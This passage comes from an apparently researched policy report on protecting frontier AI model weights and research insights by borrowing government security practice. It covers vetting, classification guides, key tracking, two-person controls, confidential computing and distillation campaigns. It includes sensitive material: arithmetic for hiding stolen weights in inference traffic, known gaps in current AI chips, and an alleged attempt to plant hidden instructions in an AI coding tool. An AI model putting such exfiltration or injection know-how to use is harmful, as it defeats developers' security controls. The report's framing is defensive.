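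Those rights are reasonable for ordinary job applicants but awkward for counterintelligence, because a spy could use the report to learn what the company knows. According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all. A company could avoid part of the problem by using its own investigators, but it would have to hire and train them first.

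Other laws limit what the company may ask and how it may use the answers. California employers generally can't ask about criminal convictions until they have made a conditional offer, and must then consider each case individually. They normally can't hold past marijuana use against an applicant, though the state exempts jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance. The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts medical questions, including those about mental health. A company that copied the SF-86 word for word would therefore be asking several questions illegally.

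The SenL-5 restrictions on departing staff would face a similar obstacle. California does not enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. A company can still require a former custodian to keep its secrets, but it probably can't stop that person from working for a rival for a year.

Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether intensive monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, citing California's privacy law and the Illinois law on biometric data. The Illinois law requires written consent before a company collects a fingerprint or face scan, so it applies to door locks that identify staff this way. Consent is easy to get from people who want the job. The bigger risk is a lawsuit over a mistake in the paperwork, because the company could be liable to every employee who used the door.

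Discrimination law has the widest effect. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and immigration law separately forbids most of them to prefer citizens over refugees and many permanent residents. Both laws have exceptions for government requirements, such as a clearance required by a federal contract. A company that adopts TS/SCI rules voluntarily can't rely on those exceptions, so it may break the law by reserving a job for citizens, which the government is allowed to do.

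### Foreign staff

Executive Order 12968, from 1995, limits clearances to US citizens. Naturalized and dual citizens can qualify. A foreign national with rare expertise can sometimes get a "limited access authorization" for a specific project, if the government can investigate the person's past ten years and would be willing to release the classified information to that person's country. Contractors' staff can get this authorization only up to the Secret level. ICD 704 also requires US citizenship for SCI and allows exceptions only for a compelling need.

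The citizenship rule would exclude many people at AI companies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023, according to Just Security. The rule would exclude a smaller share, because that figure includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied overseas. No company publishes such figures for its own staff. China is the most important case. Among researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

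According to Just Security, The Information reported that the administration floated barring foreign employees of US laboratories from frontier models, but left the idea out of a June 2026 executive order because industry objected. Still, a Commerce Department directive to Anthropic that month locked the company's own foreign staff out of two models for about two weeks.

Just Security proposes technology control plans instead. Defense contractors, chip makers and universities have used these plans for decades to decide which foreign employees may see which controlled technology. An AI company would vet people according to the harm they could do:

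- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- People who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking, would go through a review of their foreign ties.
- The few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would answer a detailed questionnaire, face scrutiny adapted from SEAD 4, and stay under continuous vetting.

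The arms export rules contain a precedent for reviewing foreign ties. Under one provision, nationality alone does not bar a person from receiving military technical data, and the employer instead looks for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business ties. An AI company would also have to log what people ask its models and what the models answer, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. In other industries it is enough to record who opened which file.

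Some cases would still need a license. Exceptions in the commercial export rules cover nationals of many partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each application covers one person, who has to stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. The government's policy is to refuse licenses for sharing military technical data with Chinese nationals, so a company would probably have to keep them out of weapons-related testing.

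Judging people by contacts and conduct is fairer than judging them by passport, and it covers citizens too. But the two tests overlap more than supporters of the plans tend to admit. A researcher who grew up in Shanghai will usually have parents there whom they visit and call every week, and those count as substantive contacts. A foreign government could also use those ties to threaten a researcher who has done nothing wrong. A company can reduce the conflict by limiting the researcher's access. Someone who only sends questions to a model and reads the answers can't hand over its weights, even under threat. This protects weights much better than it protects research ideas, which researchers need to know to do their jobs.

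Thiergart and colleagues have not worked out what screening of non-US citizens, or of staff in other countries, would be equivalent to screening an American in the United States.

### Borrowing the government's investigators

The June revision of the SL5 Standard names two ways to vet people at the highest levels, a formal government partnership and, as the second choice, the Sensitivity Levels. Under a partnership, federal investigators and adjudicators would do the vetting, and federal reinvestigation rules would replace the 18- and 13-month schedule. The task force considers this the strongest option but notes that it needs the government's participation and perhaps new legal authority.

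A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, directs agencies to protect frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries and to work more closely with AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Just Security reports that the memorandum lists help with personnel vetting as one form this work may take, for companies that want it. Some think voluntary help is too little, and *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of these companies as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision.

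*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to vet AI researchers in sensitive roles. One is to extend the clearance process to them. The other is a tailored investigation that uses only some parts of that process, such as a check for ties to foreign intelligence, and does not grant a clearance.

One advantage of full clearances is that the system for granting them already exists. A company could take on classified work, obtain a facility clearance and sponsor its weight custodians, who could then also receive classified briefings about the spies targeting them. But a clearance requires a need for classified information, and agencies must keep the number of cleared people to a minimum. Custodians who need the briefings would qualify, but if a company invented a need in order to get several hundred engineers investigated, an agency ought to refuse.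 Anyone the company sponsored would also have to meet the citizenship rule.

A tailored check avoids both problems. Nuclear power provides a precedent. Since 1986, federal law has required fingerprints and an FBI criminal history check for people with unescorted access to a commercial reactor, most of whom never see classified information. Congress could pass a similar law for people with direct access to the weights of designated models. Such a law could also create the government requirement needed to relax the rules in employment law.

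Just Security suggests that counterintelligence information could stay with the government, which would send the company only a recommendation about each person. Congress could also override the procedural parts of ICRAA for a narrow set of AI jobs. This would solve the problem that Lyons raised, but an engineer might lose a job because of a secret file that neither she nor her employer can read, and the file might be about someone else with the same name. A government applicant who fails vetting can often appeal, and any scheme for AI companies should include an appeal to someone allowed to see the file.

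It would also need a deadline for resolving alerts. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors complained to DCSA that they have no reliable timetable for resolving continuous-vetting alerts, and that an open alert can stop a person from moving to a new program. Roughly 984,000 contractor employees are enrolled in the system. An AI company with only 20 people allowed to copy its weights would quickly feel the effect if three of them had unresolved alerts.

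### Catching spies and losing researchers

Gekker and colleagues argue for stronger vetting by citing North Korean operatives who have used stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get remote technology jobs in the United States. They also cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for the benefit of China.

The North Korean cases are the better argument for vetting, and a company can act on them without government help. Someone using a stolen identity will struggle to get past an in-person interview, a fingerprint check and an investigator's conversation with a former neighbor. The Google case is less clear because the engineer had a real identity and career, and an ordinary background check at hiring might have found nothing. Rules on reporting foreign travel and outside work might have exposed him later or deterred him, but only if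 someone checked his reports against other records.

The usual argument for vetting as a deterrent is that even an imperfect system forces a spy to lie repeatedly, in writing, to people who compare the answers. Vetting also gives honest employees a routine way to report that they are being blackmailed or courted by a stranger. The Performance Accountability Council says that continuous vetting continues to find useful information that neither the person nor anyone else had reported.

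Spies are rare, so vetting can flag far more honest people than spies. Suppose that two of a company's 1,000 researchers work for a foreign state, and that its vetting flags 80 percent of spies and 5 percent of honest people. It would flag about 52 people, of whom one or two would be spies. A government adjudicator is supposed to resolve doubt against the applicant, and a company that followed this rule would turn away about 50 honest researchers. Among 50 custodians, the same vetting would wrongly flag only two or three, few enough for the company to investigate each case properly or move the person to other work.

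Strict vetting would lose a company both the people it rejects and others who would never apply, because they don't want to describe their debts and therapy to an employer or because a rival would let them start sooner. Gekker and colleagues, who favor more vetting, warn that overly strict rules can slow research and make a company less attractive to the best people. Just Security adds that China actively recruits from the same pool of researchers, so a policy that drives them out of American companies could give China the knowledge the policy was meant to protect.

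The case for the strictest vetting depends on how many people it covers. In Gekker and colleagues' rankings, more than 20 leaders and experts placed enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. That seems about right if a company plans to check its whole staff. The case is much stronger for the few dozen people with direct access to the weights, because the company can pay them well for the intrusion and replace the few who refuse. But a background check covers a person's past, and some people with clearances have gone on to leak secrets, so the company would still need technical limits on what any one custodian can do.

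## Which files and ideas would have to be protected, and who would keep track of them?

Full protection would have to cover the finished weights, almost every file made from them, and a small set of research ideas. The government's way of deciding what is secret would work well here, because a company can write down in advance what to protect and for how long. The government's way of counting copies would work badly, so a company would do better to track the decryption keys and the machines allowed to use them, and to require two people for any action that could let a copy out. Ideas are the hardest to contain because many of them can be passed on in a conversation.

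### Classification guides and markings

Officials use classification guides to record their decisions about what is secret, so that everyone else knows what to mark. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification* subpart for agencies, a guide must state precisely which elements of information need protection, the classification level of each, a concise reason for classifying it, and a date or event for declassification. It can also list what is unclassified. Agencies must review their guides at least every five years.

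Most marking is derivative classification, based on a guide or a source document. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification* section requires contractors to train for this every two years, identify themselves on each document they mark, and list their sources. If the sources have different declassification dates, the new document takes the latest. Simply copying a document is not derivative classification, but the copy falls under the same controls as the original.

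Under the rules on classification by compilation, facts that are harmless individually can become classified when combined. A rival would learn little from a single setting used in a training run, but could learn from the complete list how to train a similar model.

The SL5 draft has no equivalent of a classification guide. Thiergart and colleagues name broad categories to protect: models above a capability threshold that the company sets, research and software that would help an adversary build similar models, and the models' inputs and outputs. They give no rule for the many by-products of training, so a company would have to write its own.

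### One training run, file by file

Suppose a company spends 90 days training a model with a trillion weights, and the finished model meets the company's threshold for full protection. The government would ask whether each related file restates the model or generates it in new form. A private company could ask more directly what a thief could do with the file.

| Item | Full protection? | Reason |
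|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) | Yes, unless tests show that one is below the threshold | A late checkpoint is nearly the finished model |
| Compressed copies | Yes | They work almost as well and are easier to steal |
| Fine-tuned versions | Yes | They keep nearly all of the original's ability |
| Smaller models trained on the large one's outputs | Only if they meet the threshold themselves | They have some of its ability but none of its weights |
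| Optimizer state | Yes, in practice | It usually sits in the same files as the weights |
| Training code | As a research secret | It can't answer questions, but it shows how to build the model |
| Evaluation results | Depends on the content | A score is harmless, but a working cyberattack is not |
| Model outputs | Not one by one | A huge collection could train an imitation |

Because nobody knows in advance when a model in training will cross the threshold, the company should protect the whole run from the first day and release early checkpoints only after testing them. The government's rule for drafts is a useful precedent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding classified information* section, contractors date and mark working papers, destroy them when they are no longer needed, and treat any kept for more than 180 days as finished documents. A checkpoint would need a much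 shorter limit, probably a few days, because the model could be nearly out of date after 180 days.

Optimizer state is the training program's record of how each weight has been changing. Adam, a common training method, keeps two extra numbers for every weight, which take up 8 terabytes for this model at 32 bits per number. A thief can't run a model from this record, and one who already has the weights can resume training without it with modest extra effort. The company could store the record separately under lighter protection, but that would save little.

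The smaller models are the most debatable case. A strict reading of "generate in new form" would cover any model trained on a protected model's answers, including cheap products that pose little danger. Testing each small model to decide whether it needs protection is more sensible, as long as the testers also try to retrain it, as a thief would. The company should leave a margin below the threshold to allow for abilities the tests miss.

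### Which Top Secret counting rules still apply

Whether Top Secret documents must still be numbered, signed for and counted every year depends on who holds them. Under the eCFR rules, agencies must keep records of distribution, copying and inventory only when technical, physical and personnel measures are not enough to deter and detect unauthorized access.

Contractors have stricter duties, unless the agency supervising them directs otherwise. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor must:

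- appoint Top Secret control officials, who keep the records of access;
- take an inventory every year;
- get a receipt for every transfer, inside or outside the site;
- number each item, and record it when it is finished, leaves the site or becomes 180 days old;
- have two authorized people destroy it, and keep the destruction record for two years.

The numbering rule is unclear for electronic files. It applies "regardless of media", but the same section gives the example of a contractor showing that files on an approved classified system don't need individual numbers. A contractor would be wise to get its agency's answer in writing.

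All this suits paper, because a stolen document leaves a gap that the next inventory will reveal. Copying weights leaves no gap.

Counting weights would also produce many records. Suppose each chip has room for 100 gigabytes of the 2-terabyte model. One running copy then occupies 20 chips, and a fleet of 10,000 chips holds 500 copies. If each copy reloads once a day, the company would need 182,500 receipts a year, none of which would show whether anyone had read a chip's memory. It is also unclear what to number, because one chip holds only a twentieth of the model, but five hold a quarter, which RAND says might be dangerous for some designs. Hourly checkpoints would add 2,160 files over the 90 days, and the company would delete most of them before the annual count.

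### Tracking keys and machines

Keys and machines are much easier to count. The company would encrypt the weights wherever it stores them and keep a register of every chip allowed to run them, with its location and approved software. Before using the weights, a chip would prove its identity and show what software it started with, a step called attestation. A key service would check this evidence against the register, release a key that only that chip can use, and log the release.

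Thiergart and colleagues require an identity that the manufacturer builds into each chip, attestation, key storage that the surrounding computer can't read, and a tamper-evident log of the checks. Current chips only partly provide these features.

A log can be made tamper-evident with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. If E_n is the newest entry and H is the hash function, the log stores

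F_n = H(F_(n−1), E_n)

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If a separate department receives the latest fingerprint every few minutes, the people who run the log can't rewrite it unnoticed. But they could still leave entries out. The key service must therefore be the only way to get a key, and the company should regularly compare its log with the list of jobs that were supposed to run.

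The register also misses copies on machines it does not list. NSA's *Data Pillar* recommends a data catalog that automatically detects changes in what data an organization holds and where. A company could similarly run automatic scans of its network for large files that look like weights.

Encryption makes destruction easier too. The eCFR rules require agencies to destroy classified information so that nobody can reconstruct it. When a National Security Agency equipment list covers the destruction method, agencies must use equipment on that list. Deleting a key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable at once, which is practical for thousands of checkpoints. It doesn't help if someone has already copied the key or an unencrypted file. The company should also shred drives that leave service, which means it can't return a faulty one under warranty.

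Anyone who knows that classified information may have been lost must report it immediately, and the agency then investigates and assesses the damage. A company might never find proof that its weights were stolen, so it should treat a key release with no matching job, or a registered chip missing from its rack, as a possible loss.

### Two people for every risky operation

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two-person integrity in Red Zones, which means that nobody may be alone with the machines there. It also requires dual authorization, which means that a computer refuses certain commands until two people approve them. The company chooses the commands, with emphasis on those involving protected models or their keys. For operations on the weights, one of the two people must be a SenL-5 custodian.

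Cryptography can enforce this by splitting a key K into two shares. One person gets a random string of bits R, and the other gets S = K ⊕ R, where ⊕ puts a 1 wherever two bits differ and a 0 wherever they match. Either share alone is indistinguishable from random bits, but R ⊕ S gives back K. Losing either share would destroy the key, so a company would probably prefer a scheme that lets, say, any three of five custodians act together.

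If two of a company's 50 custodians are spies and the system picks pairs at random, only one of the 1,225 possible pairs would include both spies. The two could choose each other if custodians picked their own partners. NIST's guidance suggests rotating these duties to reduce collusion.

A more common failure will probably be that an honest colleague approves a request without reading it. Nobody will carefully check 500 reloads a day. Two people should approve the description of a job once, and the machines can enforce it at every reload. Staff can then focus on rare and dangerous operations, such as writing weights to a drive or adding a machine to the register.

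### Why ideas are harder to contain than weights

Besides the weights of a single model, a thief could steal the methods used to build it, which can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to these methods. It defines algorithmic insights as the new techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, whether in training, later refinement or use. For language models from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A thief would still need chips, data and skilled engineers to use the stolen insights.

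A limit on outbound data can't stop an important insight from leaking if it takes only a few sentences to explain. The insight may also exist in code, chat messages, slides and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Outsiders can infer some insights from how a product behaves.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack. Six are new to their study of insights, including coaxing an employee into talking, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and exploiting former employees. The 20 experts they consulted considered human spying the most serious threat. Only one of them had expertise in AI research, so the group was probably better at judging the threats than at judging how much the defenses would burden researchers.

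The study defines five insight security levels (ISLs) for the same five classes of attacker as RAND's scale for weights.

| Level | Attackers | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Basic security, such as software that detects intrusions |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments with codewords, access lists and separate nondisclosure agreements; no personal devices for AI research |
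| ISL4 | Leading state institutions in most operations | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two-person access; travel rules; soundproof rooms |
| ISL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Isolated facilities built to SCIF standards; cleared staff who each work in one top compartment; no remote work; possibly housing on site |

Each level adds to the protection of weights but does not replace it. A company could choose different levels for weights and insights, such as SL4 and ISL2.

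### Compartments and open research

To join an SCI compartment, a person is "read in". They sign a nondisclosure agreement, and then a security officer explains what the compartment protects and adds their name to an access list. When the work ends, the person is "read out". Their name is removed from the list, which can end their access to files, and they are reminded that they must still keep secret what they remember.

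ISL3 copies much of this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the effect of compartments with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who selects training data and wants to know how another team's efficient training recipe depends on that data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the other team's leader sends a summary. At ISL3, someone inside the other compartment writes a version with the secret details removed, and a monitoring system logs the transfer. At ISL4, two people approve the transfer, her copy has a hidden identifying mark, and her computer automatically tags any document she bases on it. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works in the other compartment, and the answer arrives on a drive at a designated handoff point.

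Dr. Chen has only one question, but real research problems lead to many. If an answer takes two working days instead of ten minutes, a problem that needs ten exchanges takes a month. The person who writes the summary also has to guess which details matter to Dr. Chen. Separate teams may repeat each other's failed experiments, and fewer people can notice a mistake, including one that makes a model unsafe.

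In return, a spy in one compartment learns only part of the method, and repeated requests to other compartments leave a record. The experts largely agreed that strict measures were useful against strong attackers and very costly. They disagreed about whether protecting particular insights was worth the cost.

How strictly to protect an insight probably depends on how long it will stay valuable and how many people need it. Some insights lose their value within weeks because a rival finds the same thing, while others stay valuable for years. A company could put a few long-lasting insights in strict compartments, each with a small team, and share the rest on an ordinary need-to-know basis. Putting all research in strict compartments would slow the company down, and rivals would soon discover much of it anyway.

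AI assistants make compartments harder to maintain. A coding assistant that can search the whole company's code may show one team another team's secrets, and a model trained on that code may repeat them. Each strict compartment would need an assistant limited to that compartment's files, which would make the assistant less useful.

### When a protected model is out of date

The Code of Federal Regulations lets an official tie declassification to an event instead of a date, and an event suits AI models better. A company's guide could say that full protection ends when anyone can download a model that performs similarly on a named set of tests. Since that could happen within a year, the company should review its guide with each new model rather than every five years.

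Government contractors can't declassify anything themselves. They have to ask the agency, even after the declassification date on the document has passed. A company protecting its own weights could decide alone, but the manager whose budget pays for the enclave should not make the decision.

Declassifying an old model would mean moving it to cheaper servers with ordinary security and running it in more places, but the company would still keep it as a trade secret and not publish it. Before declassifying it, the company would have to check what the old weights reveal about newer models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can expose some of the techniques used to make them. If the current model uses the same unpublished design, the old one may need protection for longer than its own abilities justify.

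Under the government's rules, contractors must keep protecting information after it leaks, until the agency tells them otherwise. That would make little sense for weights that are already public. But if only one foreign state has stolen them, continued protection still keeps them from other states and from criminals.

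## Can weights protected this way still serve customers?

Weights protected this way can still serve customers if the rules restrict access to the weights but let anyone with an account receive the model's answers. The draft SL5 Standard does not allow this, because it keeps protected models on a network with no public connection. To sell access to a protected model, a company would have to open a gateway that the draft forbids, and today's AI chips only partly offset the risk of doing so.

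### Access to the weights and access to the answers

Only cleared people in accredited facilities can access Top Secret and SCI information. A commercial model is available to anyone who pays, and it often runs in data centers owned by other firms, some of them abroad. For example, OpenAI has agreed to run its models on Amazon's cloud for business customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*.

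Someone who reads a secret report can write down what it contains, so reading it is nearly the same as having it. A model's customer sees a few hundred words of output but none of the trillion weights that produced them. A company can therefore apply need-to-know to the weights alone, which affects dozens of engineers, or to the answers as well, which affects every customer.

Whether a model needs limits on who can access its weights or on who can use it depends on the danger. Restricting access to the weights is enough to protect against theft. But if the worry is that a customer will use the model to break into a bank, guarding the weights doesn't help, and someone has to decide who may use the model. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and have access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next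 model’s release*). Limits on who can use a model, like this one and that month's export directive to Anthropic, leave the weights as easy to steal as before.

Thiergart and colleagues want to protect a model's outputs as well as its weights, since a rival could use the outputs to imitate or reverse engineer the model. They expect that a company close to automating AI research would get more value from using its models internally than from selling access to customers. They may be right, but until a company reaches that point, customers' money helps pay for its chips. In a May 2025 talk (*Security*), Thiergart listed as an open problem whether inference, meaning running a finished model, could continue at all at SL5.

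### What a public gateway would let through

Suppose a company departs from the draft and builds one gateway for a service that answers a billion requests a day. The draft's screening rules cover prompts, so detectors would have to check every request, and people would review those the detectors quarantined. If the detectors flagged one request in 10,000, reviewers would get 100,000 a day. At a minute each, the reviews would take about 210 people, and customers would have to wait for them to finish. The company would do better to refuse flagged requests immediately and have people study a sample afterwards.

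Outgoing traffic is harder to handle. A billion answers a day, at 500 tokens each and 4 bytes per token, come to 2 terabytes, the same size as a trillion-weight model at 16 bits per weight. The draft's bandwidth cap assumes that the model is much larger than the traffic, and Thiergart and colleagues say that the company needs other controls when that isn't true. An intruder who hid stolen weights in 1 percent of this traffic could take a 4-bit copy of the model in 25 days.

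One such control would rerun a random sample of requests on a separate machine and compare the answers. An answer carrying a piece of the weights would not match. Chips differ slightly in how they round numbers, so answers that carry no stolen data would sometimes differ too. A careful thief could hide some data within that margin, though much less than without the check.

### Confidential computing, step by step

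The gateway separates customers from the weights, but it doesn't protect the weights from the data center's staff or from a hacker who has taken over a server. A company can encrypt the weights on disk, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them to use them, and whoever controls the server can then read them from memory.

Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. Cloud customers typically use it to keep their data from the cloud company, and an AI developer could use it to keep its weights from the firm that owns the building. An AI server has a host processor, which runs the operating system and moves files around, and several accelerators, the AI chips that do the model's arithmetic. The design that Thiergart and colleagues call for assumes that an attacker already controls the host. It works roughly as follows:

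1. **Identity.** The manufacturer builds a secret key into each accelerator, for example by burning it into tiny fuses. The host can't read the key, and others can check signatures made with it.
2. **Startup.** The accelerator accepts only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. It records a fingerprint of everything it loads.
3. **Attestation.** The company's key service sends the accelerator a fresh random number. The accelerator signs that number together with its fingerprints and sends them back. The signature shows that a genuine chip produced the report, and the random number shows that nobody is replaying an old one.
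4. **Key release.** If the fingerprints match its register, the service sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this accelerator can open it.
5. **Decryption.** The encrypted weights pass through the host, which can't read them. The accelerator shuts the host out of part of its memory and only then decrypts the weights there.
6. **Links between chips.** A large model occupies many accelerators. They check one another's identities without relying on the host and encrypt everything they exchange.
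7. **The answer.** The accelerator encrypts its output before it lets the host back into that memory.

The order matters in the fifth and seventh steps, because a host that has access even a moment too long could copy the data it can reach. If everything works, an attacker who controls the host can shut down the service or delete the file, but can't read the weights.

Confidential computing would do much to reconcile need-to-know restrictions with serving the public. A cloud company's administrators could run the machines without usable access to the weights, so the developer would not have to vet all of them as custodians. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among security priorities for AI, and ranked a related idea, a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights, eighth.

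### What current chips leave exposed

Commercial accelerators don't yet do all of this. Thiergart and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whose memory isolation and checks on code depend on a "trusted execution environment", a protected area inside the host processor. An attacker who breaks into that area may be able to get around the accelerator's protection, so the developer has to trust the host processor as well as the AI chip.

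Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Weights must be unencrypted while the chip computes with them, so someone who opens a server and attaches probes in the right place might read them. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection wherever unencrypted data exists, possibly including circuits that erase the data when they detect interference. Without that protection, confidential computing is a poor reason to relax the building rules in a rented hall, because a landlord's technician who can't read the weights through the host's software may still be able to read them with tools and unsupervised access to the server.

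A third gap is that current chips can't block harmful sequences of approved operations. The draft suggests two remedies. One, merging operations into larger units, doesn't require the chipmaker's help but may make the software harder to write.

Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its next platform, Vera Rubin, would extend confidential computing across a whole rack, including the host processors, the accelerators and the links between them. That should make it easier to protect models too large for one server. But the developer still has to trust the host processors inside the protected area, and wider coverage doesn't by itself stop a probe.

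Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the developer's need to trust the host. The accelerator controls its own memory isolation, and its firmware checks that tasks run in an approved sequence, which also addresses the third gap. Thiergart and colleagues consider the design promising. Ascend chips are made by the Chinese company Huawei, so an American developer would have to persuade its own suppliers to build something similar rather than buy the product. New security features take years to reach a chip, and buyers must request them before the design is settled. The drafters leave open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

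### Copying a model by asking it questions

Even a perfect chip would not stop distillation, in which a student model learns from the answers of a stronger teacher model. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities without anyone copying the teacher's weights. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, and companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

Training a model on another model's answers can take very little data. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and made 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, all 5,000 would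 fit through a 1-megabit-per-second link in under three minutes.

Commercial campaigns are much larger. Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in about a month, so looking at one account at a time might reveal nothing.

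On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on what they called "industrial-scale" distillation by six Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) give the details:

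| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organized campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, for reasoning, writing and legal work among other skills |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT since mid-2025, to improve its Kimi models at software and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 for its Qwen models |
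| MiniMax | Extraction of step-by-step reasoning and training data, and attempts to slip hidden instructions into Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code |
| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 |

The companies allegedly hid their location by buying access through gray-market resellers known as "transfer stations". They spread requests over pools of premium accounts and removed identifying details. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson who credited the country's progress to "self-reliance" and asked Washington to stop making false accusations.

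The advisory describes distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. Several American developers separately reported copying, which is strong evidence that it is widespread, but the claim that it is the core of development is harder to accept. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, NDTV notes, and a company using it still needs advanced chips. The US government doesn't object to all distillation. In July, when the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and condemned only covert, industrial distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

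The agencies recommend checking customers' identities more strictly and watching for accounts that run day and night. They also suggest giving customers suspected of copying the model less detailed reasoning, or secretly switching them to a weaker model. The secret switch could hurt honest customers, because a company that runs automated jobs overnight looks much like a copier and can't complain about a downgrade it doesn't know about.

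Securing a model's weights is less valuable once the model is on sale, because rivals can open accounts and copy some of its capabilities through distillation. Stealing the weights would still give them more, because they would have the whole model at once and the developer couldn't cut them off by closing an account. If no outsider can query a model, outsiders can distill it only by breaking in or getting an insider's help.

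### Commercial models on classified networks

Several commercial models have already run on classified networks. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026) describes how an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of OpenAI's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases in May 2025. The weights were to be installed on a supercomputer called Venado. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes the passage.

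By late August, Venado was running o3 on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The machine has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, and researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share it for work such as studying how plutonium ages. One person at Los Alamos told Keating they were surprised by "how fast people became dependent on" the model.

The Pentagon has relied on cloud services. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only chatbot from a leading developer available on classified networks, where outside providers offered it. Later that month President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.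 The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* reports that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates the safety filters, and cleared OpenAI engineers work alongside the government. The company won't put models on "edge devices", meaning equipment in the field. OpenAI says this is to keep the models out of autonomous weapons, but it also keeps the weights off hardware that an enemy could capture.

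These cases show that a frontier model can work well without the internet, on approved machines, for cleared users. They are much weaker evidence that anyone can guard weights to a Top Secret standard while selling the model, because o3 was already available to the public when it arrived at Los Alamos. OpenAI also kept the weights in commercial data centers, so a thief had no reason to attack a nuclear weapons laboratory to get them. The classified network mainly protects the government's questions and data, such as a question about a warhead and the data that goes with it.

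The number of users is also very different. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* counts about 15,000 scientists across the national laboratories, while a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. Carrying weights by hand also slows updates. When Los Alamos announced that o3 was running on its classified network, OpenAI had already released GPT-5 to the public.

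The Pentagon agreement is a more useful precedent for a developer than Los Alamos, where a copy of the weights went onto a government machine. Under the Pentagon terms, the developer keeps control of how its model runs and supplies its own cleared staff. A company could organize a hardened commercial site in a similar way, with a small vetted team inside and customers reaching the model only through the gateway.

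### Three ways to arrange the protection

The least disruptive arrangement is to fully protect only unreleased models. This matches the draft's main use case, and it protects a model while its lead over downloadable models is largest and outsiders cannot yet distill it. The weights move to ordinary servers on release day.

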